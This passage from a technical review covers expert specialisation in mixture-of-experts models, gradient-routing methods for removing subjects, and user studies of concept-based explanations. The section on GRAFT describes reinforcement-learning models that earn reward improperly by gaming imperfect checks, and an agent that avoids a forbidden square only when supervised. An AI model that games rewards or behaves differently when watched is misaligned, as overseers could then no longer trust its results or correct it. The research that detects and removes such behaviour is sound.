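As a positive control, Salomone and colleagues applied their method to Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model in which earlier work had found separate experts for languages and tasks. They measured the overlap between two families as the number of experts in both divided by the number in either. In Qwen3, the average overlap was 0.60 between two languages and 0.19 between a language and a task. In Command A+, the figures were 0.49 and 0.40, a much weaker separation. These figures show that the method can find families in a routing record, but they don't test whether the removal experiment would detect a true module. The study also had no negative control,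 meaning a model known to have no modules.

Besides covering only one model, the study has other limits. The table compares languages only with languages and capabilities only with capabilities, so it doesn't show how removing the Arabic family affects mathematics or code. Each family also appears to consist of the same 16 expert numbers in every layer. If so, the test could miss a group of specialists whose numbers differ between layers, because expert 30 in one layer has no built-in connection with expert 30 in the next.

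Salomone and colleagues suggest that Arabic separates cleanly because its script and vocabulary are distinctive, whereas mathematics, code and general reasoning share computations. This can't be the whole explanation, because Chinese also has a distinctive script but did not separate cleanly. They acknowledge that they can't explain why Arabic is special.

### Experts as narrow specialists

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) are more optimistic about individual experts. They argue that most have a job narrower than "biology" or "code", such as closing brackets in LaTeX (a typesetting language), completing phrases after "and", or supplying place names in descriptions of Iranian provinces.

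An expert can run yet contribute almost nothing, so their method ranks texts by the size of the expert's output multiplied by the router's weight. A language model reads the 20 top-ranked texts, along with the words the expert promotes most strongly, and writes a one-sentence label. Another language model then uses the label to judge which of 20 new texts activated the expert. Ten of them did, and the other ten activated other experts. Most experts in the three models tested had F1 scores above 0.8.

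To test whether the labels describe how the experts affect the model's output, Herbst and colleagues wrote new sentences from the labels alone. For an expert labeled with idioms, for example, a sentence might contain "the elephant in the room", where "the" should activate the expert and the expert should make "room" more likely. They tried 20 sentences for each of 30 experts in OLMoE. In most cases the intended expert was among the eight that contributed most to the expected word. On sentences written for other experts, it was inactive 80% of the time.

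This is good evidence that the labels predict when an expert runs, but weaker evidence about what the expert does. OLMoE runs only eight experts per token in each layer, so almost any expert that runs and helps at all will be in the top eight. The test also measures contributions without removing any experts, so it can't rule out that another expert would have supplied the same word. Herbst and colleagues recommend treating labels as tentative and checking them by removing experts.

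Removal tests support some labels in small models with very simple experts. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, trained models of about 80 million parameters with 1,024 experts per layer, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. They judged about 15% of the experts to be clear specialists and 65% to be moderately mixed. Blocking one geography expert lowered the probability of geographical words by 23%, and blocking one expert for words about time lowered the probability of those words by 34%. Blocking the experts they chose for numbers and for connecting words such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router rarely selected those experts on the test sentences. Blocking random experts also had no effect, but an expert picked at random from 1,024 would usually have been inactive anyway.

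### Experts with many unrelated topics

The texts on which an expert contributes most may be a small part of what it processes. In *RouterInterp* (October 2026), Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde looked at the whole range of texts that the router sends to each expert. They argue that an expert typically handles many narrow, largely unrelated topics. One expert in their study runs on both "spices and herbs" and instructions to a C compiler.

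They used sparse autoencoders to break the model's activations into features, then found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select each expert. They sorted the features by meaning into about 50 groups. If an expert had one coherent subject, its 20 features should all fall into one group. If the features were a random assortment, they would fall into about 16.6 groups:

50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6.

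The averages were 11.3 groups for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE. Experts are therefore more coherent than a random assortment, but far from limited to a single subject. But the count treats all 20 features equally, so an expert used mostly for one topic and occasionally for ten others would look just as mixed as one used equally for all eleven.

Lasy and colleagues offer two reasons why training might produce such mixtures. First, topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering. Second, training usually rewards using the experts equally, so when a batch of text covers only a few subjects, the router has to spread each subject over many experts.

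Lasy and colleagues' method, RouterInterp, bases its explanation of each expert on 45 predictive features instead of the texts that activate the expert most strongly. A language model then used the explanation to predict whether the expert would run on a new text. The average F1 was 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE. In the same test, Herbst and colleagues' labelling method scored 0.38 and 0.31, respectively. For 19% of OLMoE's experts, the labels from Herbst and colleagues' method were so narrow that they scored zero.

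These scores are much lower than the earlier ones above 0.8, but the tests differ in difficulty. Herbst and colleagues used equal numbers of positive and negative texts, so a judge that always answered "yes" would score 0.67. The same judge would score 0.26 on the RouterInterp test, where only 15% of the texts were positive. Herbst and colleagues also chose positive texts from those with the strongest contributions, while Lasy and colleagues used any text containing a token that the router sent to the expert. An expert can have a clear job when it contributes most and still run on many other topics.

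The two results are compatible. A narrow label may be enough for someone who wants to know what an expert's strongest effects look like, but not for someone who plans to delete the expert, because the label leaves out most of the occasions on which it runs. Lasy and colleagues likewise argue that when an expert seems to specialise in a language, the findings show that it takes part in processing that language but leave open what else it does. Their own evidence concerns when experts run, so it doesn't show how much harm deletion would cause on each topic.

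### Structure that crosses expert boundaries

Specialisation may exist at a smaller scale than the expert. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (November 2026), Zhou, Zheng and colleagues examined individual neurons inside the experts of six models. They scored each neuron by the total size of its contribution to the layer's output, taking the router's weight into account. They then selected the highest-scoring 6.25% of neurons in each layer for each of nine kinds of text, covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code.

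The neurons selected using two samples of the same kind of text overlapped by 58% to 74%, compared with 15% to 24% for samples of different kinds and about 6% expected from random selection. Shared experts explain only part of the overlap between samples of the same kind. When Zhou and colleagues kept the number of selected neurons in each expert fixed but chose the neurons at random, the expected overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points lower than the actual overlap.

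These neuron groups don't have the same boundaries as the experts. For each kind of text, the researchers found the experts that held more than their share of the neurons selected for that kind alone. These experts made up 13% to 23% of the total and held 66% to 83% of those neurons. They also received 4 to 26 percentage points more of the matching text, depending on the model. But they contained neurons for other subjects too.

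An expert might have 60 neurons that matter for mathematics and 40 that matter for medicine, in a model whose experts usually have more neurons for medicine. The router would send it a lot of mathematics, so it would look like a mathematics expert in the routing record, but deleting it would also remove the 40 medical neurons. This could explain why Salomone and colleagues found that families of experts chosen from routing records had real effects on their own texts but also damaged others. Nobody has yet examined the neurons of Command A+ in this way.

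The neuron groups reflect the form of a task as well as its subject. Within the same subject, the neurons selected for multiple-choice questions and those selected for writing tasks overlapped by only 35% on average. The score also measures the size of a neuron's contribution, which isn't the same as its importance. Zhou and colleagues report that removing the top neurons for a subject harms the model's performance on that subject, which is better evidence that the model depends on them.

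## Training methods that assign jobs to chosen parts of a network

Audits of mixture-of-experts models have found few clean divisions that formed by themselves during training. Developers can also choose the divisions in advance. Some methods require a subject label for every document, while others need only the boundaries between documents or labels for a small part of the data.

### Experts tied to named domains

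In the most direct approach, described in *DEMix Layers* (2021), each layer of a language model has one expert per domain, and a label recording where a text came from determines which expert runs. A medical paper would train the medical expert and leave the other experts unchanged. After training, developers can add an expert for a new domain, combine experts for a text that fits no single domain, or remove an expert to restrict what the model can do.

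FlexOlmo, from 2025, also uses predefined domains but trains the experts separately and then merges them into one model. Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners, also from 2025, assigns jobs by cognitive function rather than by subject. It divides a pretrained language model into four experts modelled on networks in the human brain, with functions such as language, logic and social reasoning.

A domain expert that works alone has to learn everything its texts require, including basic grammar. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested DEMix on two million children's stories, with four of the 48 story topics set apart from the rest. They scored each model by a compute ratio:

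ratio = (training an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss) / (the ordinary model's full training).

A ratio of 0.5 means the model predicts a topic as well as the ordinary model did halfway through its training. DEMix scored 0.18 on the four topics and 0.25 on the others. Roland and colleagues' own method, GRAM, runs a large shared part of the network on every text, and it scored 0.95 on the four topics and 0.94 on the others.

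Roland and colleagues attribute DEMix's poor result to each expert having to learn the basics from little data. That can't be the whole explanation, because DEMix also did badly on the remaining 44 topics, which supplied most of the data. Roland and colleagues also mention that making all the experts the same size, as DEMix did, is a weakness when some domains are much larger than others.

### Document boundaries instead of domain names

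Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, argue against using named domains because labels for a whole training set are hard to obtain, often ambiguous and influenced by people's biases. Fixed domains also make it harder to use the model on a new domain. They assume that the words in one document usually share a domain, so training their model, EMO, requires document boundaries but no domain labels.

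The routing rule has three steps:

1. The router gives each token a probability for every expert, as in an ordinary mixture of experts.
2. It averages these probabilities over the document and keeps the d experts with the highest averages. These form the document's pool.
3. Each token chooses its experts from the pool only, and the router rescales the probabilities within the pool so that they add up to 1.

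Suppose a router chooses among experts A, B and C for a two-token document, with a pool size of two and one expert per token. The router gives the first token probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the second token 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The averages are 0.35, 0.35 and 0.3, so the pool is A and B. The second token would otherwise have gone to C, but now goes to B with a weight of 0.4 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.8.

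When trained with a fixed pool size, the model worked well only with about that many experts, so Wang and colleagues drew a new size at random for each document. They also computed the usual penalty for uneven use of experts over many documents, so that it only requires different documents to use different experts. When computed over a few documents at a time, the penalty pushes the tokens of one document towards many different experts, which is the opposite of what the pool is for.

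The main test model had 14 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active for any token, and was trained on a trillion tokens. For each subject in two collections of exam questions, the researchers used a small set of sample questions to rank the experts, then kept the top ones and deleted the rest. Keeping 32 of the 128 experts lowered EMO's accuracy by about 1 percentage point, while a standard model trained on the same data lost about 10. With 16 experts, EMO lost about 3 points and the standard model about 15. With all 128 experts, EMO scored 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than the standard model on four of five groups of benchmarks and slightly higher on the fifth.

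People can recognise the divisions that formed. When Wang and colleagues grouped tokens by the experts they used, the standard model's groups were kinds of word, such as prepositions and definite articles, while EMO's were subjects, such as health and US politics. An AI system wrote these descriptions. In a comparison of 24 domains labelled by people, most pairs of domains used similar experts in the standard model and much less similar ones in EMO, which also suggests that EMO's experts divide by subject.

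These tests measure whether a subject's experts are enough to answer questions on that subject. Wang and colleagues suggest that deleting those experts could be a future way to remove the subject from the model, but the tests don't measure whether this would work. On a miscellaneous category of questions that belong to no one subject, small sets of experts were less accurate than models of the same size trained from scratch. The researchers left this category out of their averages.

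Wang and colleagues also state that human-defined domains limit a model's overall performance. They cite FlexOlmo and a similar method in support, but their main comparisons are with standard mixtures of experts and dense models, none of which has human-defined domains. Their results therefore show that a model can do without such domains, but not whether the domains would have made it worse. DEMix's low scores are also weak support for the claim, because GRAM uses named domains too and performs close to an ordinary model. However, GRAM names only a few narrow domains and leaves everything else in the shared part, so it doesn't test dividing a whole training set into domains. *DEMix Layers* suggests that using labels together with domains discovered in the data might lead to better assignments.

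### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, leave the model's predictions alone and control only where it learns. Training on an example then works as follows:

1. The model processes the example in the usual way, and every part can contribute to the prediction.
2. Training works backwards from the error to find the gradient, which describes how a small change in each weight would change the error.
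3. On the way back, a mask multiplies the gradient at chosen places, usually by 1 or 0. People decide in advance which mask goes with which kind of data.
4. Training updates the weights, and the example changes only those that the mask left open.

For a layer with output a and mask m, the layer passes on

m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a),

where "stop", as before, keeps the value but blocks training updates. The two terms always add up to a, so the mask has no effect on the prediction. If m is 0, no update gets through.

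In the clearest demonstration, an encoder compresses each image of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers, and a decoder reconstructs the image from them. Cloud and colleagues let images of 0 to 4 train only the top 16 numbers, and images of 5 to 9 only the bottom 16. They also penalised large values in the encoding to encourage the halves to specialise. This separation is not automatic, since an encoding learned from one group of digits alone was good enough to reconstruct the other group with little error.

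To check whether the bottom half lacked information about 0 to 4, the researchers trained a second decoder, which they call a certificate, to reconstruct all ten digits from that half alone. Training the certificate could not change the encoder. The certificate learned to reconstruct 5 to 9, but its output was nearly the same for every image of 0 to 4. The main decoder, which received both halves, reconstructed every digit. The certificate is a more demanding check than showing that the bottom half represents 5 to 9 well, though a more powerful decoder might still recover information that the certificate missed.

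Every image in that experiment had a label. In larger datasets, people can label only some of the relevant examples. Gradient routing then depends on absorption, in which the part of the network assigned to labelled data also learns from unlabelled data of the same kind. In Cloud and colleagues' explanation, the labelled examples create useful features in the assigned part, and those features also reduce the model's errors on related unlabelled examples. This leaves less error to drive learning in the rest of the network, so the same features don't form there.

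In one test of this idea, researchers let the word "California" update only a single entry of a language model's internal vector. Words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also lined up with that entry, although the researchers had not routed them. Related words have similar vectors in most language models, so part of this result might have appeared without absorption.

Cloud and colleagues tested whether they could remove a topic from a small model trained on children's stories. They added neurons to the model, routed stories about forests and trees to them during training, and deleted them afterward. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, this removed more of the topic than training a model without the labelled stories (data filtering). It also made the model worse at other stories, and the harm increased as more data was routed.

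The damage was severe in a larger model of 700 million parameters. The researchers chose 20 words related to virology and routed them to a small group of neurons. Deleting the group raised the loss on virology text by 1.69, but it raised the loss on ordinary educational text by 1.94. They then retrained the model briefly on ordinary text to repair it, and on two virology documents to see how easily the knowledge came back. After this retraining, the loss was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion on virology text, but only 0.03 higher on ordinary text. So the deleted neurons held more knowledge of virology than of anything else, but the model needed the repair to work well without them.

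### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trace some of this damage to the place where the mask acts. Blocking the gradient at a layer's output also changes the updates that all earlier layers receive. Their variant, Selective Gradient Masking, computes every gradient normally and then discards the ones for weights that the example should not change. It sets aside a small group of weights for the target subject and sorts the training data into three kinds:

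- Text labelled as the target subject updates only the dedicated weights.
- Text that is certainly about something else runs with the dedicated weights set to zero, so that the rest of the model learns to manage without them.
- All other text, including any of the target subject that the labels missed, trains the whole model in the ordinary way.

After training, developers set the dedicated weights to zero for good.

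The researchers first tried to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on the same children's stories in English and Spanish. They knew the language of every story, so they could hide any share of the Spanish labels. Data filtering lost much of its effect when even 1% of the Spanish stayed in the training data. Selective Gradient Masking lost effectiveness much more slowly as the share of missing labels rose, and it beat Cloud and colleagues' version on both languages. The model trained with it learned English somewhat less well than a model trained on filtered data.

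To measure how much unlabelled Spanish got into the general weights, Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models on all the English plus varying amounts of Spanish. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the masked model had seen 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the dedicated weights were gone, it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000. The ratio is

0.965 million / 144 million ≈ 0.007.

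They call this ratio leakage, which differs from leakage in a concept layer. Data filtering has a ratio of 1 by definition. With their method, the ratio fell steadily as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, and in the largest model it stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of labels missing. The trend is encouraging, but it covers a narrow range of very small models. Spanish is also easy to separate because so many of its words never occur in the English stories.

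The same model gave some direct evidence of absorption. The researchers turned off all masking and measured the updates that new stories would cause. Spanish stories would have changed the dedicated weights far more, relative to their size, than English stories. The general weights would have received updates of similar size from both languages. Shilov and colleagues conclude that the size of an update can't be the whole explanation.

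Biology is harder to separate from related subjects. This test used a model with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia, and an automatic classifier labelled each article by subject. Biology made up 3.7% of the text. One comparison model was trained without the biology articles, and a stricter one also without those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table gives the compute penalty, which is how much less computation an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. A high penalty on biology means that biology was successfully removed.

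| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, biology only | about 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Filtering, neighbouring subjects too | about 95% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5–6% |

Filtering gives negative penalties on general subjects because the computation saved on biology goes to other articles. Selective Gradient Masking removed the most biology knowledge with a small penalty on general subjects, which Shilov and colleagues report as 5% in one place and 6% in another. The removal was also hard to undo. Bringing the model back to an ordinary model's level in biology took 92 million tokens of further training on the subject, the same as after strict filtering. It took only 13 million after a standard method for removing knowledge from a finished model.

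Neighbouring subjects are set back much more than general ones. Leaving out the biology articles set those subjects back by only 7%, so most of the 38% setback must come from the masking itself. Absorption could explain this, because a medical article without a biology label still uses the dedicated weights. Some of the medical knowledge the model learns from it probably ends up in those weights and is removed along with the biology.

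### Several removable modules in one model

Roland and colleagues' GRAM extends the idea to several subjects. The model uses a large core for every text and has a small module for each chosen subject beside the core in every layer. In a model with 800 million parameters, the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code. Training on a text about one of these subjects always updated that subject's module but updated the core only half the time. On general text, training switched on a random module a fifth of the time so that the core would work equally well with and without it.

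Once trained, a GRAM model can run with any combination of its modules. Roland and colleagues compared five such combinations with five models trained separately on filtered data. The two groups had roughly equal compute ratios on general text, on the subjects kept and on the subjects removed, but GRAM took a fifth of the computation. When the researchers gradually raised one module's output from zero to full strength, performance on its subject rose to the ordinary level and performance on general text stayed the same.

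The modules also worked together, although they had never all been switched on at once during training on labelled text. Adding the other three modules did not change performance on virology. A rival method, which trains small add-ons for a finished general model, got worse at every subject when the add-ons ran together. Roland and colleagues say they don't yet know why GRAM is better at combining modules.

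### A detector that decides only where learning goes

A label can describe behaviour as well as subject matter. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the well-rewarded kinds of attempt more common. An attempt can sometimes earn full reward without properly solving the task, because rewards are imperfect. Developers can penalise attempts that a detector flags, but this makes any unwanted behaviour the detector misses comparatively more rewarding. Cloud and colleagues saw a simple case in a grid world where the penalty for reaching a forbidden square applied only under supervision. The trained agent avoided the square when supervised and headed for it otherwise.

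Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, keep the detector out of the reward. Their method, GRAFT, freezes a pretrained language model and adds two small sets of neurons, called adapters, to every layer, one to keep and one to delete. Both run during every attempt at the task. Each attempt updates both adapters unless the detector flags it, in which case only the adapter marked for deletion is updated, by twice as much. The doubling makes up for the update that the other adapter misses. Without it, training would favour flagged attempts less, and the detector would become a hidden part of the reward. The adapter to be kept is also trained by itself on separate problems so that it can work alone later.

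In the main test, a model with 8 billion parameters solved arithmetic puzzles by writing code. It could earn the reward improperly in three ways, and the detector recognised only one of them. The starting model behaved improperly in 4.7% of attempts. Penalising flagged attempts eliminated the detected kind, but the model then behaved improperly in an undetected way in about 26% of attempts. Under GRAFT, the complete model showed the detected behaviour in up to 38% of attempts. Deleting the marked adapter reduced improper behaviour of all kinds to 1.6%, and the model then solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than the starting model on a version that could not be gamed.

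Updating both adapters on every attempt and then deleting one left the rate at about 22%, so the result depended on routing. But the test provides little evidence about absorption. The detected behaviour already earned full reward, so the undetected kinds offered no advantage and never became common during training. In some smaller tests with a 135-million-parameter model, undetected kinds kept appearing during training and still vanished after the deletion, so the lack of advantage cannot fully explain their absence. Ward and colleagues consider their evidence for absorption weak. In exploratory experiments, update sizes did not separate the two adapters as clearly as Shilov and colleagues had found for Spanish and English.

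GRAFT's advantage also depends on the training tasks. In a version of the puzzle test where only half the problems could be gamed, it did no better than a simpler method that asks for the unwanted behaviour in the prompt during training and drops the request afterwards. Ward and colleagues chose tasks in which a reward penalty fails, and they did not measure how often such penalties fail in practice.

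### When the labels or boundaries are wrong

Missing labels harm DEMix the most. In Cloud and colleagues' experiment with forest stories, the forest expert learned only from labelled forest stories, while the other expert learned from everything else, including the unlabelled forest stories. When any labels were missing, deleting the forest expert made the model better at predicting forest stories. Absorption can't happen in this design because unlabelled forest stories never run through the forest expert.

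GRAM runs all its modules on unlabelled text, so absorption can occur. When Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels, the compute ratio on subjects the model was not supposed to know was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtered models. With complete labels, filtering remains the standard for the other methods.

Labels can also be applied to data that should not have them. Shilov and colleagues varied both kinds of error in the bilingual test, leaving some Spanish stories unlabeled and labeling some English stories as Spanish. Filtering discards the mislabeled English stories, while Selective Gradient Masking lets only the dedicated weights learn from them. Masking removed more Spanish than filtering whenever any Spanish label was missing. In most cases it also had a higher loss on English, although that gap shrank as the labels got worse. A developer choosing between the methods therefore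 has to weigh more complete removal of Spanish against worse performance on English.

The missing labels in these tests were random. Real classifiers tend to miss particular kinds of example, and when designers trained concept layers on another model's labels, consistent errors did much more harm than random ones. GRAFT's detectors also consistently miss some forms of unwanted behaviour. In a small addition task, GRAFT still almost eliminated the unwanted behaviour. But when Ward and colleagues swapped the detected and undetected forms, the trained model behaved improperly about 60% of the time. Deleting the adapter works only if what it learns from detected behaviour carries over to the undetected kind, and nobody can yet predict whether it will.

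A detector that missed examples at random caused less trouble. Ward and colleagues made theirs flag only half, a quarter or a tenth of the attempts it could recognise. GRAFT left less unwanted behaviour than a reward penalty did at each of these rates, but it often did worse at the task.

EMO uses document boundaries instead of labels, but these can also be a poor guide to subject. A long web page might contain a recipe, a travel story and an advertisement for software, and the routing rule would assign all three to the same pool of experts. The random pool sizes reduce this problem, since a large pool has room for several subjects. If the training data contained many such pages, the experts would presumably reflect how web pages combine subjects as well as the subjects themselves.

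### Knowledge that both parts need

Even perfect labels can't separate knowledge that two jobs share. Models trained on the children's stories without a topic such as alien encounters still reached an average compute ratio of 0.78 on the omitted topics, because most of what it takes to predict those stories also occurs in the others. GRAM reached 0.77 with its modules removed. A capability that someone wants to restrict may likewise rest mostly on general knowledge, and Roland and colleagues accept that clean separation may then be impossible with any method. Cloud and colleagues hope gradient routing can at least remove a narrower piece than filtering does, but the 38% penalty on medicine and its neighbours suggests this is difficult.

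Strict separation can also make the assigned part perform its job poorly. Under strict masking, Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia model had a compute penalty of 85% on biology even before the dedicated weights were removed, so it never became a competent biology model. Letting biology text update some of the shared weights reduced this penalty to 30%, but the penalty after removal also fell, from 99% to 88%. Strict masking therefore works for someone who wants only the restricted model, but also getting a full version for trusted users means accepting a little more biology in the restricted one.

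GRAFT has a similar problem in the other direction, because it can delete skills that the task requires. Both adapters learn from unflagged attempts, so those skills can form in the adapter marked for deletion. If the model behaves improperly in every attempt, there are also no good attempts to learn from. This happened in a version of a sorting task where the improper answer was much easier to find than the right one, and a reward penalty did slightly better than GRAFT.

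### Scale and tasks

These methods have been tested on models of many sizes, but the evidence from the largest models is limited. Roland and colleagues trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As size increased, both GRAM and filtering left the model further behind an ordinary one on the removed subjects, while general performance stayed close. They trained the two largest sizes only once, and at 5 billion parameters GRAM's score on the subject it kept did not fit the trend, which they attribute to their training settings. Ward and colleagues also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model, once with each method, on recorded attempts at programming tasks. About half of the attempts were improper, and a fifth of the improper ones were labeled. When a prompt asked for improper solutions, the GRAFT model produced none in 99 tasks, compared with about 30% for a model trained on perfectly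 filtered data. Without that prompt, GRAFT had no clear advantage over most other methods.

Most of the evidence on removing subjects comes from measuring prediction loss. A model with a higher loss on virology papers is probably worse at virology, but Shilov and colleagues caution that this can't establish that a dangerous ability is gone. Their models were too small for tests of such abilities to mean much. They also expect that a user could restore the missing knowledge by supplying it in the prompt. The subject modules have only been through pretraining, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

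## Studies of people using models with built-in concepts

Most of the correction experiments described so far simulated the user. In practice, users are supposed to read and correct the concepts themselves. Knab and colleagues add that users can also find out whether a failure began in the concept encoder or the label predictor.

Experiments have measured three outcomes that are easy to confuse: whether people understand a concept's name, whether they can predict what the model will do, and whether they notice when the model is wrong. A birdwatcher may know what "black wings" means without knowing how much weight the model gives it. Someone who knows the weight can predict the model's answer but may still accept it when it is wrong.

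### Understanding the names

A language model wrote the names of Steerling-8B's concepts, and it could have given a fluent name to a meaningless group of texts. Madsen and colleagues therefore tested a sample of the names on people. For each concept c, they listed the words w that were unusually common in its passages, ranked by

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w).

If "harbour" makes up 1% of the words in a concept's passages and 0.01% of all words, its lift is 100.

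They sampled 100 concepts, ten from each of the nine largest branches of a library classification and ten from the remaining branches. Nine annotators, who saw only the word lists, came up with a name for each list and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly the words formed a concept. The 303 responses, about three per concept, averaged 3.52. Annotators found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases, a borderline one in 27% and noise in 17%. Agreement was moderate, with an intraclass correlation (the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between concepts) of 0.43. The annotators were unanimous about whether the words formed a coherent concept for 53% of the concepts.

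Eight annotators then rated how well several names fitted the word lists of 34 concepts, without knowing who or what had written each name. Steerling's names averaged 3.98, names written by other annotators averaged 3.50, and the names of two similar but different concepts averaged 2.72 and 2.08.

Madsen and colleagues caution that the study supports their method of naming concepts, but not each individual name. Some concepts require expert knowledge that the annotators may have lacked, and the annotators judged names against word lists rather than the full passages. The researchers don't explain how they recruited the annotators. The words came from labelled text rather than from passages that activated the concepts inside Steerling-8B, so a name would have received the same ratings even if the model's concept had drifted from its label or carried extra information.

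### How many concepts people can use

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues studied explanations that add up weighted concepts, as a linear label predictor does. They recruited 125 people online and gave each ten photographs. Three groups had lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and ticked the ones they saw in each photograph. The ticks produced a score for each of four kinds of scene, and participants chose the one they thought the model had predicted. A fourth group saw example pictures instead of concepts.

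| Explanation | Concepts present that people recognised | Model's answer predicted | Median time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example pictures | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

The experimenters used only pictures for which the true concepts led to the model's actual answer. Anyone who ticked every concept correctly would therefore have scored 100%, so more than a third of the predictions failed because people misjudged what was in the picture. Concepts gave little advantage over examples, and results varied widely between participants.

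Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend showing at most 32 concepts. They base that limit mainly on people's preferences, since 82% chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% chose 64. Recognition had already dropped by 11 percentage points between 8 and 16 concepts, so the limit doesn't mark a point where understanding suddenly fails. The bird models of Koh and colleagues, however, use 112 concepts. A designer can show only the most influential ones, but the user then sees only part of the calculation.

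The concepts in an explanation also depend on which labelled pictures the researchers use to produce it. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier with two photograph collections. The top concepts for "hockey arena" were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with one collection, and "plaything" and "road" with the other. When they used each collection to name 123 of the classifier's neurons, 60 received very different names. One neuron was named "pool table" with one collection and "horse" with the other. Asking people whether a name makes sense wouldn't reveal this problem, because both names are easy to understand.

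An explanation can list sensible concepts and still misdescribe how a model works. One explanation of "bathroom" used "toilet", "shower", "countertop", "bathtub" and "screen door". Each of these was harder for a simple classifier to recognise than a bathroom, so it is doubtful that the model identifies bathrooms by finding those objects first.

### Predicting a model without catching its mistakes

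*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with about 3,800 people, which measured separately how well people could predict a model's output and how well they could catch its errors. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model, which adds a fixed amount for each unit of a feature such as floor area. Some participants saw these amounts, and others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two features or eight, but for nearly every apartment the two versions predicted the same price.

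In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the inner workings of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output, but they followed its advice no more closely than people given the eight-feature model with its workings hidden. Following it more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate than the participants on typical apartments.

One apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, tested whether participants would notice a model error. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. Participants who could see the $350,000 figure stayed closer to the bad prediction than those who couldn't. A repeat with 750 people and typical US prices gave the same result.

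This is a small case of misspecified structure, because a plain sum can't express that an extra bathroom is worth less in a one-bedroom apartment. People who could see the sum on their screen corrected for the resulting error less than people who couldn't.

The harm can be avoided, though. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and showing them its workings made no significant difference. In the fourth, with 800 people, showing the workings did harm again, but warning participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms largely removed the effect. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers distract people from the apartment. The model's features were recorded facts, so the experiments don't test whether people notice when a neural network has misread a concept.

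### Concept models as a second opinion

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested real concept bottleneck models on 705 people without specialist training. In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, 342 people told two species of sparrow apart, using concepts such as "striped chest". Each model had six concepts. Each participant judged ten items, and the model was right on eight of them. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements.

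| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows | Sparrows the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 | 74 |
| Its answer | 81 | 79 | 85 |
| Its answer and concepts | 83 | 82 | 90 |
| Its answer and concepts that people could change | 83 | 83 | 89 |

Concepts helped compared with no support, but in neither study was the overall advantage over seeing the answer alone statistically significant.

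The results were mixed when the model was wrong. For emails, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the model's answer. For sparrows, the figures in the table imply that people without any help were right on roughly 70% of the pictures the model got wrong, compared with about 50% for people who saw fixed concepts. That would fit with people trusting the model too much, but the study used only four such pictures and the difference was not significant.

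Experts have taken part in much smaller studies. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, asked 12 clinicians with dermatology expertise to diagnose ten skin images with help from a concept bottleneck model that was right on seven. The clinicians averaged 78.3% accuracy, but no group worked without the model, so the study can't show whether it helped them. When they changed none of the concepts, they agreed with the model 81.8% of the time, more than its accuracy justified. When they changed at least one, they had agreed with its original diagnosis 65.6% of the time. Furby and colleagues conclude that making changes helped clinicians adjust their trust in the model, but the clinicians may have made changes mostly when they already doubted the diagnosis.

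*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) reports a study of 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics. Their confidence rose significantly when they used an AI system, but their diagnostic accuracy did not. The system showed how much each clinical feature mattered to its prediction, which does not necessarily mean it had a concept layer. The result is still a reason not to treat users' confidence as evidence that an explanation works.

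### What happens when people make the corrections

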